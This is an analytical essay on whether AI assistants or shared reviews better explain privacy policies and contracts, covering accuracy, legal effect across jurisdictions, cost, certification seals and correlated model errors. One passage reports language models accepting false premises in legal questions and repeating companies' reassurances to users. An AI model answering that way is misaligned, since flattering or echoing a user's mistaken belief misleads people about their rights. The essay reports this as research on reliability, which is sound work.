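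In *Privacy Washing*, Brackin (2026) looked for promises undermined by a practice elsewhere in the same policy. Language models broke each policy into short statements and labelled them as promises or practices. Software then paired promises with practices and discarded pairs in which the two were about different things. For 123 policies collected in 2026, this reduced 95,585 possible pairs to 293. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) reviewed the remaining pairs, and a pair counted as a contradiction if at least two of them judged it to be one.

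The panel found contradictions in 15 of the 123 policies (12%) and in 42 of 115 policies from 2015 (37%). These figures do not show that policies have improved, because Brackin used different filters for the two sets. A later run used matching filters and a different panel, which also judged pairs that had been screened out of the first run as too dissimilar. The figures were then 20% and, for the 2015 policies, 41%.

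Nobody has compared the panel's verdicts with those of human experts, so the share of false alarms is unknown. A majority vote also catches fewer errors if the three models tend to make the same mistakes. Brackin describes the figures as lower bounds because the filters discard some real contradictions, but they are lower bounds only if the remaining contradictions are real.

Results from Aryal and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in their ten policies, and two of the researchers checked the output by hand. Depending on the model and prompt, only 9% to 26% of the reported contradictions were genuine. One false alarm arose because WhatsApp's policy names an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American company as the contact for privacy questions. Brackin's filters and voting may well remove errors of this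 kind, but no one can tell how many without a human check.

Even the contradictions counted as genuine can be disputed. TikTok says in its policy that it doesn't share data for advertising based on people's behaviour across different services, but also that it shares data with business partners for purposes that include advertising. The researchers counted this as a contradiction because "advertising" might include the behavioural kind. TikTok could reply that it means only the other kinds. A careful assistant would quote both passages and leave the question open.

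### Why two users can get different answers

If the parent and the photographer ask the same assistant about the same clause, they may get different answers for reasons unrelated to their circumstances.

The wording of a request makes a large difference. Aryal and colleagues gave each model a short prompt, like one an ordinary user might write, and a detailed one with definitions. When GPT-5.2 looked for contradictions, the detailed prompt raised its precision from 9% to 26%. Of the 18 contradictions the researchers confirmed, 15 were each found by only one combination of model and prompt. But for the Article 13 disclosures, GPT-5.2 did slightly better with the short prompt (94%) than with the detailed one (92%). Definitions seem to matter most when the task calls for fine distinctions, but the people who most need help with a contract are the least likely to supply them.

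Even identically worded questions can get different answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 on 500 hard questions drawn from real court cases. Each question set out the facts and both sides' arguments and asked which side should win. Each model got the same questions several times, with temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at zero. All three sometimes changed their answer. These models are out of date, and the questions were closer calls than whether a contract contains an arbitration clause. But they resemble the photographer's question of whether Larkfile's training clause conflicts with promises made to clients. Asking two or three times is an easy way to expose an unstable answer, although a model can also be consistently wrong.

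An assistant's accuracy can also depend on the language used. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025), Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues tested two versions of Gemini Flash and two small LLaMA models on legal and general tasks, including judging whether terms of service were fair. Answers in English generally varied less from run to run but were not always more accurate. The models tended to perform better in languages with grammar similar to English. All four models were small or inexpensive, and newer ones have replaced them, so the size of these differences may have changed.

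The assistant may also tell the user what they want to hear. Suppose the photographer has already decided to sign up and asks, "Larkfile keeps my clients' photos private, so it's fine to store them there, right?" The question contains a false premise, since Larkfile trains AI models on the photos. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reports that language models of the time often answered legal questions that contained false premises as if the premises were true. Ioannou and colleagues also found that their models tended to give neutral or positive answers when judging fairness, and PRISMe's chat sometimes repeated companies' reassurances.

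None of these experiments tested a user who was eager to sign, so the evidence that assistants would go along with such a user is indirect. A sensible precaution is to ask a neutral question first, such as "What may Larkfile do with the photos I upload?", and mention the plan to sign up only afterwards. A company could also write reassuring passages to get a better rating, which is a separate problem from a model's own bias.

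### What the user has to reveal

An assistant can tailor its advice only to what it knows about the user. Freiberger and colleagues point out that more personalisation would require people to disclose something about themselves, directly or indirectly. The photographer's question reveals their profession and that their clients' pictures are on Larkfile. A question about a health app's policy might reveal an illness.

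PRISMe sends the address of each site's privacy policy to a backend, a program that fetches the text and passes it to the language model. Unless users run that program themselves, whoever runs it could learn which sites they visit, even if they never ask a question. ToS;DR's extension, by contrast, looks up ratings on the user's own computer.

Unlike privacy policies and terms of service, many contracts are not public. The photographer's agreement with a hotel, for example, might forbid both sides from showing its terms to anyone else. Pasting it into a chat for an assistant to check would send it to the company that runs the model, and that could breach the agreement. The photographer would also need to read the assistant's terms, because the companies in the Stanford study train their models on what users type. Asking about Larkfile's training clause may therefore mean accepting a similar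 one.

Users can reduce the exposure by leaving out names and asking in general terms. A question like "What does this clause mean for someone who stores other people's photos?" includes most of the information needed for an answer. This works less well for a whole contract, where the prices, dates and places may identify the parties even without their names.

A more thorough solution is to run a model on the user's own computer, so that neither the question nor the contract leaves it. Freiberger and colleagues expect smaller local models to give worse explanations than a large one such as GPT-4o unless developers fine-tune them extensively. Written rules like those of Badhe and Tiwari may be a cheaper remedy. Rules they developed with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also improved the results of Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, without further training. They tested this only on hate speech, so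 it is unknown whether it would work for contracts.

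## Which parts of a verdict can be the same for every reader

The argument for sharing starts from the fact that everyone at Larkfile accepts the same words. But a verdict on those words usually combines the answers to four questions, and some of those answers depend on the reader:

- **Wording:** What does the clause require on its face?
- **Legal effect:** Would a court hold this reader to it?
- **Severity:** How much harm could it do this reader?
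- **Advice:** What should this reader do about it?

### One clause, four readers

Suppose Larkfile uses the same terms worldwide, so four people accept an arbitration clause with identical wording: a parent in Ireland, a parent in Ohio, a 15-year-old in Ohio, and a photographer in Ireland who sells wedding pictures and stores them on Larkfile.

The legal effect differs even between the two people in Ireland. The EU's main law here, *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993), protects consumers from unfair terms they did not negotiate. Its list of terms that may be unfair includes those that hinder consumers from suing, such as by requiring certain kinds of arbitration. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract normally stands. Larkfile could not avoid this by choosing American law if the contract has a close connection with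 the EU. But the directive defines consumers as people acting outside their trade, business or profession, so it covers the parent but not the photographer, at least for clients' pictures.

Even for the parent, a careful reviewer could write only "probably not binding". Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Sebestyen v Raiffeisen Bank Zrt* (2014) summarises a dispute over an arbitration clause in a mortgage, in which the EU's Court of Justice left the national court to decide whether the clause was unfair. A second law, *Directive 2013/11/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), is firmer but narrower. As adopted, it frees consumers from an agreement to use an approved dispute-resolution body if the agreement was made before the dispute arose and stops them going to court.

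In Ohio, the clause probably binds the parent. The Federal Arbitration Act makes most arbitration agreements enforceable, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the Act overrode a California rule against many class-action waivers. The 15-year-old may be able to avoid the clause, because American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. But some courts have refused to let a minor reject one clause while continuing to use the service.

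| | Parent, Ireland | Parent, Ohio | 15-year-old, Ohio | Photographer, Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Arbitration only, no class actions | Same | Same | Same |
| Legal effect | Probably not binding | Probably binding | May be able to cancel the contract | Probably binding |
| Severity | Low | Moderate, since a small claim is hardly worth bringing alone | Low, if cancelling is possible | High, since lost pictures could mean refunds and lawsuits |
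| Advice | Don't let the clause put you off suing | Accept it knowingly or choose another service | Ask a parent before signing up | Keep copies elsewhere or ask for different terms |

The last two rows are judgments, and another reviewer could reasonably change them. ToS;DR's fixed ratings give all four readers the same severity.

### How far readers agree on the wording

An arbitration clause is easy to recognise. Trained readers often disagree about other wording.

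*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied the terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT and Gemini, from the position of a consumer in the EU. Two annotators answered the same 59 questions about each service, with instructions to record only factual statements and avoid interpretation. Their answers still differed in 86 cases, about a quarter of the total. In roughly two thirds of these, only one annotator had reported anything. An annotator with experience of legal terms then went through the documents with each pair, and they resolved every difference.

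Layout may have contributed to these differences. The annotators differed only twice over Mistral's terms, which are in a single document, but 24 times over the terms for Microsoft's Copilot, which also cover other Microsoft products. Six services are too few to establish the cause, but the pattern suggests that many differences were oversights. A second reader is a good way to catch oversights, but few people would pay for two careful readings of their own.

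Other disagreements remain after careful checking. In *Building a Long Text Privacy Policy Corpus with Multi-Class Labels*, Marotta-Wurgler and Stein (2025) had law students answer questions about the privacy policies of 149 companies. A typical policy took a student 89 minutes. For the first ten weeks, the researchers met the students weekly to find the cause of each disagreement. They rewrote confusing questions, added missing answer options and corrected mistakes, but kept disagreements that came from ambiguity in the policy.

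The students agreed on 79% of answers, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, averaged only 0.55. Nearly all the students had learned consumer contract law from the same two professors, so lawyers with more varied training might agree less often. Most of the disagreement, however, involved seven of the 64 questions, so a reviewer could state most findings plainly and mark a few as disputed.

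Sometimes the question is less clear than the contract. In *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019), legal experts marked the passages that answered users' questions. They understood the question differently in 11% of cases and the policy differently in only 3%. "Who can contact me through the app", for example, could be about the app's features or about who collects data. An assistant may also misunderstand a loosely worded question. A shared database can reduce this risk by setting the question in advance, as ToS;DR does with its cases.

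People also agree more about what a document contains than about what each sentence means. *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (2021) reports a kappa (another score that allows for chance) of 0.71 for labels on single sentences, and 0.87 for whether each kind of information appeared anywhere in the policy. In *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018), researchers derived answers from different experts' annotations of 15 policies, and those answers differed only 7% of the time.

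The choice of label for a single sentence can seem almost arbitrary. *Taking disagreements into consideration* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined a well-known collection of privacy policies in which three annotators had labelled each passage. Some but not all of the annotators labelled "You can delete cookies using your browser settings" as a statement about the company's own collection or use of data. A shared verdict such as "this policy allows data sharing" is therefore easier to defend than a shared label for every sentence.

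### What a contract leaves out

If a contract does not cover something, the law often fills the gap with a default rule. That rule can depend on where the reader lives, so two people with the same contract can have different rights on that point.

One of the questions in Marotta-Wurgler and Stein's dataset is whether users can have incorrect data corrected. If Larkfile's privacy policy doesn't mention this, a verdict can accurately report the omission to every reader. But the GDPR gives the parent in Ireland a right to correction anyway, while someone in an American state without a general privacy law may have no such right. A shared verdict would therefore worry the parent needlessly if it marked Larkfile down for the omission, or mislead the American reader if it ignored it.

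Showing that a clause is missing is also hard, because a reviewer has to read the policy and every document it incorporates. One website in the dataset had 18 documents. The language models in the study, since replaced by newer ones, chose "not applicable" and "does not disclose" far too often, and on some questions they did worse than random guessing. It makes sense to do this search once, carefully, and share the result, as long as the verdict allows for different default rules.

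### Contracts that vary, stay private or lack legal force

A document can contain different rules for different readers. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, Brackin (2026) separates what a company does with data, which is often the same everywhere, from people's rights over that data, which depend on where they live. Brackin used language models to classify the policies of 123 large companies and found 77 that seemed to describe some practice clearly only in a section for one region. The count fell to 54 when limited to categories that Brackin had checked against human labels.

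An assistant reviewing a privacy policy for someone in Texas might skip the California section and miss the only clear statement that the company sells data. A good shared verdict would tell everyone about the sale and only Californians about their right to opt out. The reviewer would still have to check that the company also sells data about people outside California, since some companies treat data differently by region, for example by storing Europeans' data in Europe.

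Terms can also vary by customer. If Larkfile offered photographers a business plan with its own terms, a verdict on the consumer terms would not apply to photographers on that plan. Comparing hashes of the two texts would reveal the mismatch, but somebody would still have to review the business terms.

A verdict on a negotiated lease is harder to share because the lease's terms may be unique. Suppose a landlord agrees that a tenant may leave early by finding a replacement. Nobody else has signed that clause, so there is no existing verdict to look up and little reason to publish one, and the tenant needs a per-user review or a lawyer.

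Hundreds of colleagues may have signed the same confidential employment contract, so one review could help them all, but publishing the review with quotations might breach the contract. Reusing a verdict on a consumer contract is also risky, because the 1993 directive does not cover employment contracts. A finding that a clause is unfair to consumers may not help an employee who has signed the same words.

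Finally, a clause can be in the contract but have no legal force. A warning that "users give up the right to sue" describes Larkfile's arbitration clause accurately but is probably wrong about the rights of the parent in Ireland. If that parent believes it and drops a good claim, the clause will have prevented a lawsuit even if it is unenforceable. A popular database could spread that mistake if it repeated the clause's wording without explaining its legal effect, but leaving the clause out would mean not warning the parent in Ohio.

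Companies do little to help readers tell the difference. Pandit and colleagues found that only Chinese law applies under DeepSeek's terms, wherever the user lives, although EU law limits how far such a choice can remove a consumer's protection. Anthropic tells users in its terms that they "may have legal rights" but doesn't specify which ones.

### Adding conditions and reusing clauses

Supporters of sharing can answer many of these objections by adding conditions to the verdict. For example, a lawyer could write once, for hundreds of millions of people, "If you live in the EU and use Larkfile for private purposes, this clause probably does not bind you." Researchers already label clauses in a similar way. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes the instructions for AGB-DE, a collection of clauses from German standard terms. Annotators were to label a clause as potentially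 void if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it in court.

However, with 30 jurisdictions, two age groups and either private or business use, a single clause has 120 possible combinations of conditions. Many would have the same answer, but someone has to work out which, and check again when the law changes, even if Larkfile's text and its hash stay the same.

Supporters can also point out that private contracts contain standard clauses. The negotiated lease probably has terms about deposits and repairs that thousands of other tenants have accepted. A program could download a library of reviewed clauses and check the lease against it on the tenant's own computer, so the tenant wouldn't have to upload the lease. The same method could work for the employment contract if the library covered employment law.

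But a verdict on a clause does not always apply to another contract, because the same words may be fair in one case and unfair in another. Under the EU's 1993 directive, consumer groups can ask a court or regulator to judge terms written for general use, and can act against several companies that use similar ones. In an individual dispute, the court also considers the circumstances and all the other terms of the contract. It must resolve doubts about a term's meaning in the consumer's favour, a rule that does not apply in cases brought by consumer groups.

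Poland went further and kept a public register of clauses that courts had found unfair. *CJEU C‐119/15 / Judgment* (2016), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), describes a case about whether a company could be fined for using a clause equivalent to one on the register when it had taken no part in the original proceedings. The Court of Justice allowed this, provided the company could challenge the decision in court, including the finding that the clauses were equivalent. But *Extended legal effect of court rulings in unfair contract term cases* (2016) explains that Poland had already changed its law so that rulings no longer bound companies outside the case. Beinsured.pl's *UOKiK updated the illegal clauses register* (2019) reported that the register would continue until 2026. UOKiK, the consumer authority, later proposed giving the register an educational role, but a law passed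 in May 2025 did not include the proposal.

A tenant or reviewer can use such a register to see which clauses deserve attention, even if it is not binding. Someone still has to read the rest of the lease, because a special term at the end may cancel the standard one.

Conditions work best for wording and legal effect, where a few predictable facts, such as the reader's country and age, often settle the answer. They help less with severity, although readers can adjust a published score to their own circumstances, as users of security advisories do. They help least with advice, which can depend on facts no reviewer could foresee. In a private contract, for example, the photographer has promised a couple never to let anyone train AI on their wedding pictures. Someone has to read that contract alongside Larkfile's terms to see the conflict.

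## Cost, upkeep and the effect on companies

AI companies charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes (output) than for the text it reads (input). Suppose Larkfile's terms and privacy policy together come to 16,000 tokens, or about 12,000 words. At $3 per million input tokens, one reading costs about 5 cents. A million separate readings would cost $48,000, enough to buy 480 hours of expert review at $100 an hour.

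Three dollars is the list price of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* also lists newer models. The table uses three of them and adds the cost of a 1,000-token answer (about 750 words).

| Model | Input price per million tokens | One reading and answer | A million of them | Expert hours for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheapest) | $0.10 | 0.21 cents | $2,100 | 21 |
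| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mid-range) | $2 | 4.2 cents | $42,000 | 420 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (most capable) | $8 | 16.8 cents | $168,000 | 1,680 |

Caching can reduce these costs further. Text that Sonnet 5.5 has processed within the last few minutes costs $0.10 per million tokens to process again, and a higher initial charge extends that period to an hour. If a million people asked about Larkfile through the same app over a year, about two a minute, the total would fall from $42,000 to roughly $12,000. Separate readings are therefore cheapest for popular documents, where sharing a verdict would also save the most work.

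Prices are also falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $42,000 would become about $3,200 in a year and $250 in two. But the decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when models first reach a score to about 5-fold two years later. The benchmarks cover maths, science and games, so prices for reading contracts may fall at a different rate. Many people will also spend the savings on a better model. Moving from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5, for example, cuts the price by only a third.

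### What stays expensive

McDonald and Cranor estimated that a year's reading would include 1,462 policies. Sonnet 5.5 could read them all and write 750 words about each for around $24, and Haiku 5.5 could do it for $1.22, but the user would then need 73 hours to read the answers. An assistant saves most of that time only if it writes nothing about most documents, and the user has to trust it to pick out the clauses worth mentioning.

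Checking is expensive too. The law students in Marotta-Wurgler and Stein's study spent 89 minutes on a typical policy. Two readings of that length at $100 an hour would cost about $297. The same money would buy about 7,000 readings by Sonnet 5.5, or 141,000 by Haiku 5.5. On cost alone, a shared human review of Larkfile is worthwhile if more than about 7,000 people would otherwise use Sonnet. If AI prices fall 13-fold next year and lawyers' fees don't, that threshold will rise to about 92,000.

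That comparison favors the assistants because nobody has checked their answers. Having two people check each private answer as thoroughly would cost $297. Cheap reading therefore gives people much less reason to share the reading, but they still have almost as much reason to share the checking.

### Who pays for a shared review

In practice, nobody can collect the $48,000 and spend it on experts, because it is spread across a million separate 5-cent payments made by users or by the companies that run their assistants.

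People can also benefit from a shared review without contributing to it, which is known as free-riding. The parent can look up Larkfile's grade without giving ToS;DR anything. A profitable shopping app can also use the grade for free, because the licence allows commercial reuse. If a review that costs $297 were worth one cent to each of a million users, it would be worth $10,000 in total, but no single user would have a reason to pay for it.

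ToS;DR asks for donations every six months. It describes money as its "biggest danger" and reports that volunteers mostly cover the costs themselves. The project is not a legal person, so a French association manages some of its rights and finances. Fundraisers naturally stress need, but the fall to one consistently active reviewer in May 2026 suggests that the project is short of people, whether or not it is short of money.

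Open Terms Archive had a stronger sponsor in France's ambassador for digital affairs, who supported it from January 2020 to January 2026. It also received European Commission money through NLnet. It is now looking for funds to keep going.

Sponsors can also change their plans. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) announced that it would relaunch its privacy-focused product reviews in a new magazine. In August 2026, it closed the free website that had held them, according to the forum post *Mozilla's "Privacy Not Included" has sunsetted* (2026). The person who posted didn't know why, and found no equally extensive product list in the magazine. The closure may have had nothing to do with lack of money, but readers still lost a searchable collection of verdicts.

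### Small services and changing terms

An obscure service's policy takes about as much work to review as a famous service's policy of the same length. For a photo lab with 400 customers, a $297 review comes to 74 cents per customer, compared with 4 cents for a reading by Sonnet 5.5. Volunteers are also less likely to have heard of the lab than of a famous service. ToS;DR acknowledges that few of the services in its database have a grade.

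Yet people may most want help with small services. In a 2009 version of their study of software shoppers, Bakos and colleagues found that people were more likely to open the licence agreement of a smaller company, or of one that gave its software away. They suggest that shoppers rely on reputation with large companies. A per-user review can help with small services because an assistant can read their terms even if no one else has asked about them.

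Every change in the terms adds to the cost of a shared verdict. PURE has changed its terms about once every three months, so repeating the $297 review each time would cost nearly $1,200 a year. If all 480 documents in the European Commission's database changed that often, reading every version in full twice would take 5,700 hours a year, about the work of three full-time employees. At $100 an hour, that would cost $570,000 a year, which a public body could easily afford but ToS;DR could not. Reviewing only the changed lines would cost much less, but someone would still have to notice when a new clause alters the meaning of an old one.

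### When the reviewed company pays

Charging the company avoids the free-rider problem, because a company that doesn't pay doesn't get a verdict. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year, and visitors could see the seals for free. But Edelman (2006) pointed out that a certifier that charges this way earns a fee for every seal it issues and nothing when it rejects an applicant.

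*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether TRUSTe's seals identified better websites. The study compared TRUSTe's January 2006 member list with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave a different email address to each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed programs from each site on a virtual computer and scanned for spyware.

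Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison covered only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, dubious sites have the most to gain from buying it. TRUSTe's early members were trustworthy companies, which gave the seal a good reputation that later members could exploit. None of the 28 members in January 1998 failed the tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman judged former members by their later behaviour, so the increase reflects a change in which sites held the seal rather than a decline in individual sites.

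Edelman's findings warrant caution because he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and the tests measured spam and spyware more than whether a site kept to its privacy policy. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings on similar grounds. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful one had to change something first. It added that one of the four sites Edelman had criticised by name was on its member list by mistake and had never held a seal.

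Payment by the reviewed company does not fully explain the result either. Companies also paid up to $7,000 a year for a rival seal from BBBOnLine, and only 3 of its 287 holders in the sample failed the tests. That is too few sites to show that the seal was better than no seal, but its holders did not have TRUSTe's problem. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what they reported about themselves. Few companies bought the stricter seal. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 when Edelman wrote the paper, and then closed the programme to new applicants.

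America's consumer protection agency, the FTC (2015), alleged that TRUSTe had also skipped promised annual checks more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. Skipping a check saved work, and visitors could not tell from the seal whether the check had been done.

If Larkfile paid for its own grade, readers would need to know who had paid, when the reviewer last checked the terms, and how many applicants the reviewer had rejected. They would need similar information about a free assistant whose maker earned money by referring customers to Larkfile.

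### Can a few careful readers protect everyone?

Most people may not need a review. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde argued in 1979 that a minority of informed buyers can push a seller to offer everyone better terms. Larkfile cannot tell which customers read its terms, so it has to offer the same terms to all of them. If enough readers would refuse a bad clause, Larkfile would lose more from their refusal than it would gain from the clause, so it would drop the clause.

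Suppose Larkfile makes $10 a year from each customer and the AI training clause would bring in another $1. If a share *r* of its customers read the clause and leave, Larkfile makes $11 × (1 − *r*) for each original customer instead of $10. The clause pays unless *r* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. More generally, if the profit per customer is *p* and the clause adds *g*, readers deter the company only when

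*r* > *g* / (*p* + *g*)

Schwartz and Wilde gave a pricing example in which one third of buyers had to be informed. The required share depends on the costs, as it does here.

Real readers are far rarer than that. Bakos and colleagues found only one or two per thousand shoppers, and at that rate Larkfile would profit from any clause that brought in more than about 2 cents per customer. They also calculated that software companies would do better to lose every customer who read the licence than to promise maintenance and support, a term that favours buyers. This would probably remain true if readers were 10 to 100 times as common. They did not conclude that the terms must therefore be bad, because companies may also worry about their reputation.

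AI could make informed customers more common. Arbel and Becher (2022) argue that smart readers could significantly affect the market even if only a modest share of consumers used them. But customers also have to act on what they learn. If 27% of Larkfile's customers used an assistant and a third of those left, the share leaving would just reach the 9% in the example. If only a tenth left, because the rest had friends or photo archives on Larkfile, 91% of customers would need an assistant. ToS;DR's extension has far too few users to have this effect by itself.

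Arbel also warns that companies might give worse terms to people who don't use smart readers. This would undermine the original argument, which depends on the seller being unable to tell the groups apart. If Larkfile could recognise customers whose assistants check contracts, it could drop the training clause for them and keep it for everyone else, so their checking would no longer protect other customers.

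### Public grades and private advice

Private advice affects a company mainly through lost sales, which the company may not know how to explain. If 50,000 people close their Larkfile accounts after a warning from an assistant, Larkfile may blame its prices. Larkfile can learn what to change from a public verdict that quotes the training clause. Journalists can also report the verdict and rivals can use it in advertising, so it can damage Larkfile's reputation among people who have never looked up a grade. An assistant's maker could get some of the same effect by publishing its most common warnings about Larkfile, but those warnings would then be a shared verdict.

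Companies sometimes respond to public criticism. In 2025 Mozilla introduced terms for its Firefox browser that gave it a licence to use information people typed into the browser. Mozilla said it needed the licence for basic functions such as searches, but users objected publicly and it rewrote the terms, as TechCrunch reported in *Mozilla rewrites Firefox’s Terms of Use after user backlash*. Users were reacting to the text itself, so the case is evidence that publicity can influence companies, not that grades can.

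The dispute over TRUSTe is closer to a test of a public verdict. Edelman named particular sites, and a commenter writing for TRUSTe below its reply acknowledged that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. TRUSTe could have removed them earlier, but its own complaints process had apparently not been enough. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and found that none had led TRUSTe to require a member to change its practices, although TRUSTe maintained that complaints had led it to expel one company.

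Both organisations depended on a reputation for protecting privacy, so they had unusually strong reasons to respond. News reports also tend to cover companies that back down rather than those that wait for the criticism to pass, so these cases cannot show how often publicity works. Publicity probably works least on companies that customers cannot easily leave, and on businesses such as the photo lab, whose terms journalists are unlikely to write about.

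## Errors that reach many people at once

Separate readings avoid a single point of failure only if assistants make their mistakes independently. The more correlated their errors are, the more likely it is that many people will get the same wrong reading, as they would from a mistaken shared verdict.

### The same average, a different spread

Suppose N people each want to know what a clause means, and each has a probability p of getting a wrong answer. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. With a shared verdict, r = 1 because everyone gets the same answer.

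On average, a share p of the readers get a wrong answer, whatever the value of r. Correlation affects how much that share varies from one clause to another:

variance = p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N]

To derive this, we score each reader 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of scores has covariance r × p(1 − p). The variance of the average score is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N², which simplifies to the formula.

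With a million readers and p = 0.05, 50,000 people get a wrong answer on average. The table gives the standard deviation (the square root of the variance, converted into people). It also gives the number of fully independent readers whose errors would vary as much, which is N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

| Correlation between readers' errors | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent readers |
|---|---|---|
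| 0 | 218 people | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 21,800 people | 100 |
| 0.5 | 154,000 people | 2 |
| 1 | 218,000 people | 1 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 between readers' errors makes the standard deviation 100 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. Having many readers therefore offers little protection unless their errors are almost completely independent.

The correlation makes no difference to the parent alone, whose risk of bad advice is 5% either way, but it matters more for the public. If errors are independent, about 950,000 people get a correct warning about each bad clause, which may be enough to put pressure on Larkfile. With a shared verdict, everyone gets a correct warning about 19 of every 20 bad clauses, and nobody is warned about the remaining one. A company that knew which clause reviewers had missed would have no reason to drop it.

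The comparison also assumes that both kinds of review are equally accurate. If careful checking cut the error rate of a shared verdict to 2%, an average of 20,000 people would get a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 140,000. Both figures are lower than those for private assistants with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.5. A carefully checked shared verdict can therefore be the safer choice, even though its errors reach everyone.

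### A million users of one assistant

Most people will choose from a handful of assistants. Suppose a million users divide evenly among three assistants that err independently, and each assistant gives all its users the same answer. The million conversations then contain only three independent readings, so the standard deviation of the number of people who get a wrong answer is 126,000.

Users of one assistant don't always get the same answer, because they word their questions differently and the models' answers vary somewhat at random. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured how much the randomness helps. The main comparison used two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can answer with or without first writing out its reasoning. Each version answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated how often two wrong answers to the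 same problem matched.

On two multiple-choice tests, the models' wrong answers matched 74% to 77% of the time with reasoning on and 59% to 65% with it off. Random picks among the wrong options would match 33% of the time on one test and at most about 11% on the other, which had ten options. Matches were generally less common in open-ended mathematics, where there are many more ways to be wrong. Reasoning reduced the number of errors but made the remaining ones more alike.

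A model can also make the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong and looked for errors that appeared in all of them. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller models did, but about as many, or slightly more, that appeared every time. These models are older, but the result suggests that if the photographer asks the same assistant about the training clause three times and gets the same answer, that is weak evidence that the answer is right.

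Asking a different model may help more. Of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made every time, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6%. That figure leaves out questions that Llama got wrong only some of the time, so it somewhat overstates how independent the two models were.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes algorithmic monoculture as the tendency of models that share components, such as training data, to fail on the same inputs. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop.

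*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether language models behave this way. It used models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards and measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
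|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, as did models with the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

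These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r measures whether they are wrong on the same questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured r directly for more recent models. It tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on picking the better of two AI responses in 400 cases where the right choice was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. In the example of a million readers, that correlation would give a standard deviation of 163,000 people.

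AI models also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from the events themselves, because a surprising outcome makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The models are also old. Spiro found no sign that their errors had spread to people on a forecasting site, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

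A more basic objection is that any estimate of monoculture depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. If some questions are hard for everyone, two unrelated models will often fail together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Most of the apparent excess correlation shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both this paper and the study it reanalyses.

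The result also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed independent, because the analysis attributed all their shared errors to the difficulty of the questions. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added models from other companies. They concluded that the Hugging Face data do contain some monoculture, since the models clustered by origin, but that the HELM data are inconclusive.

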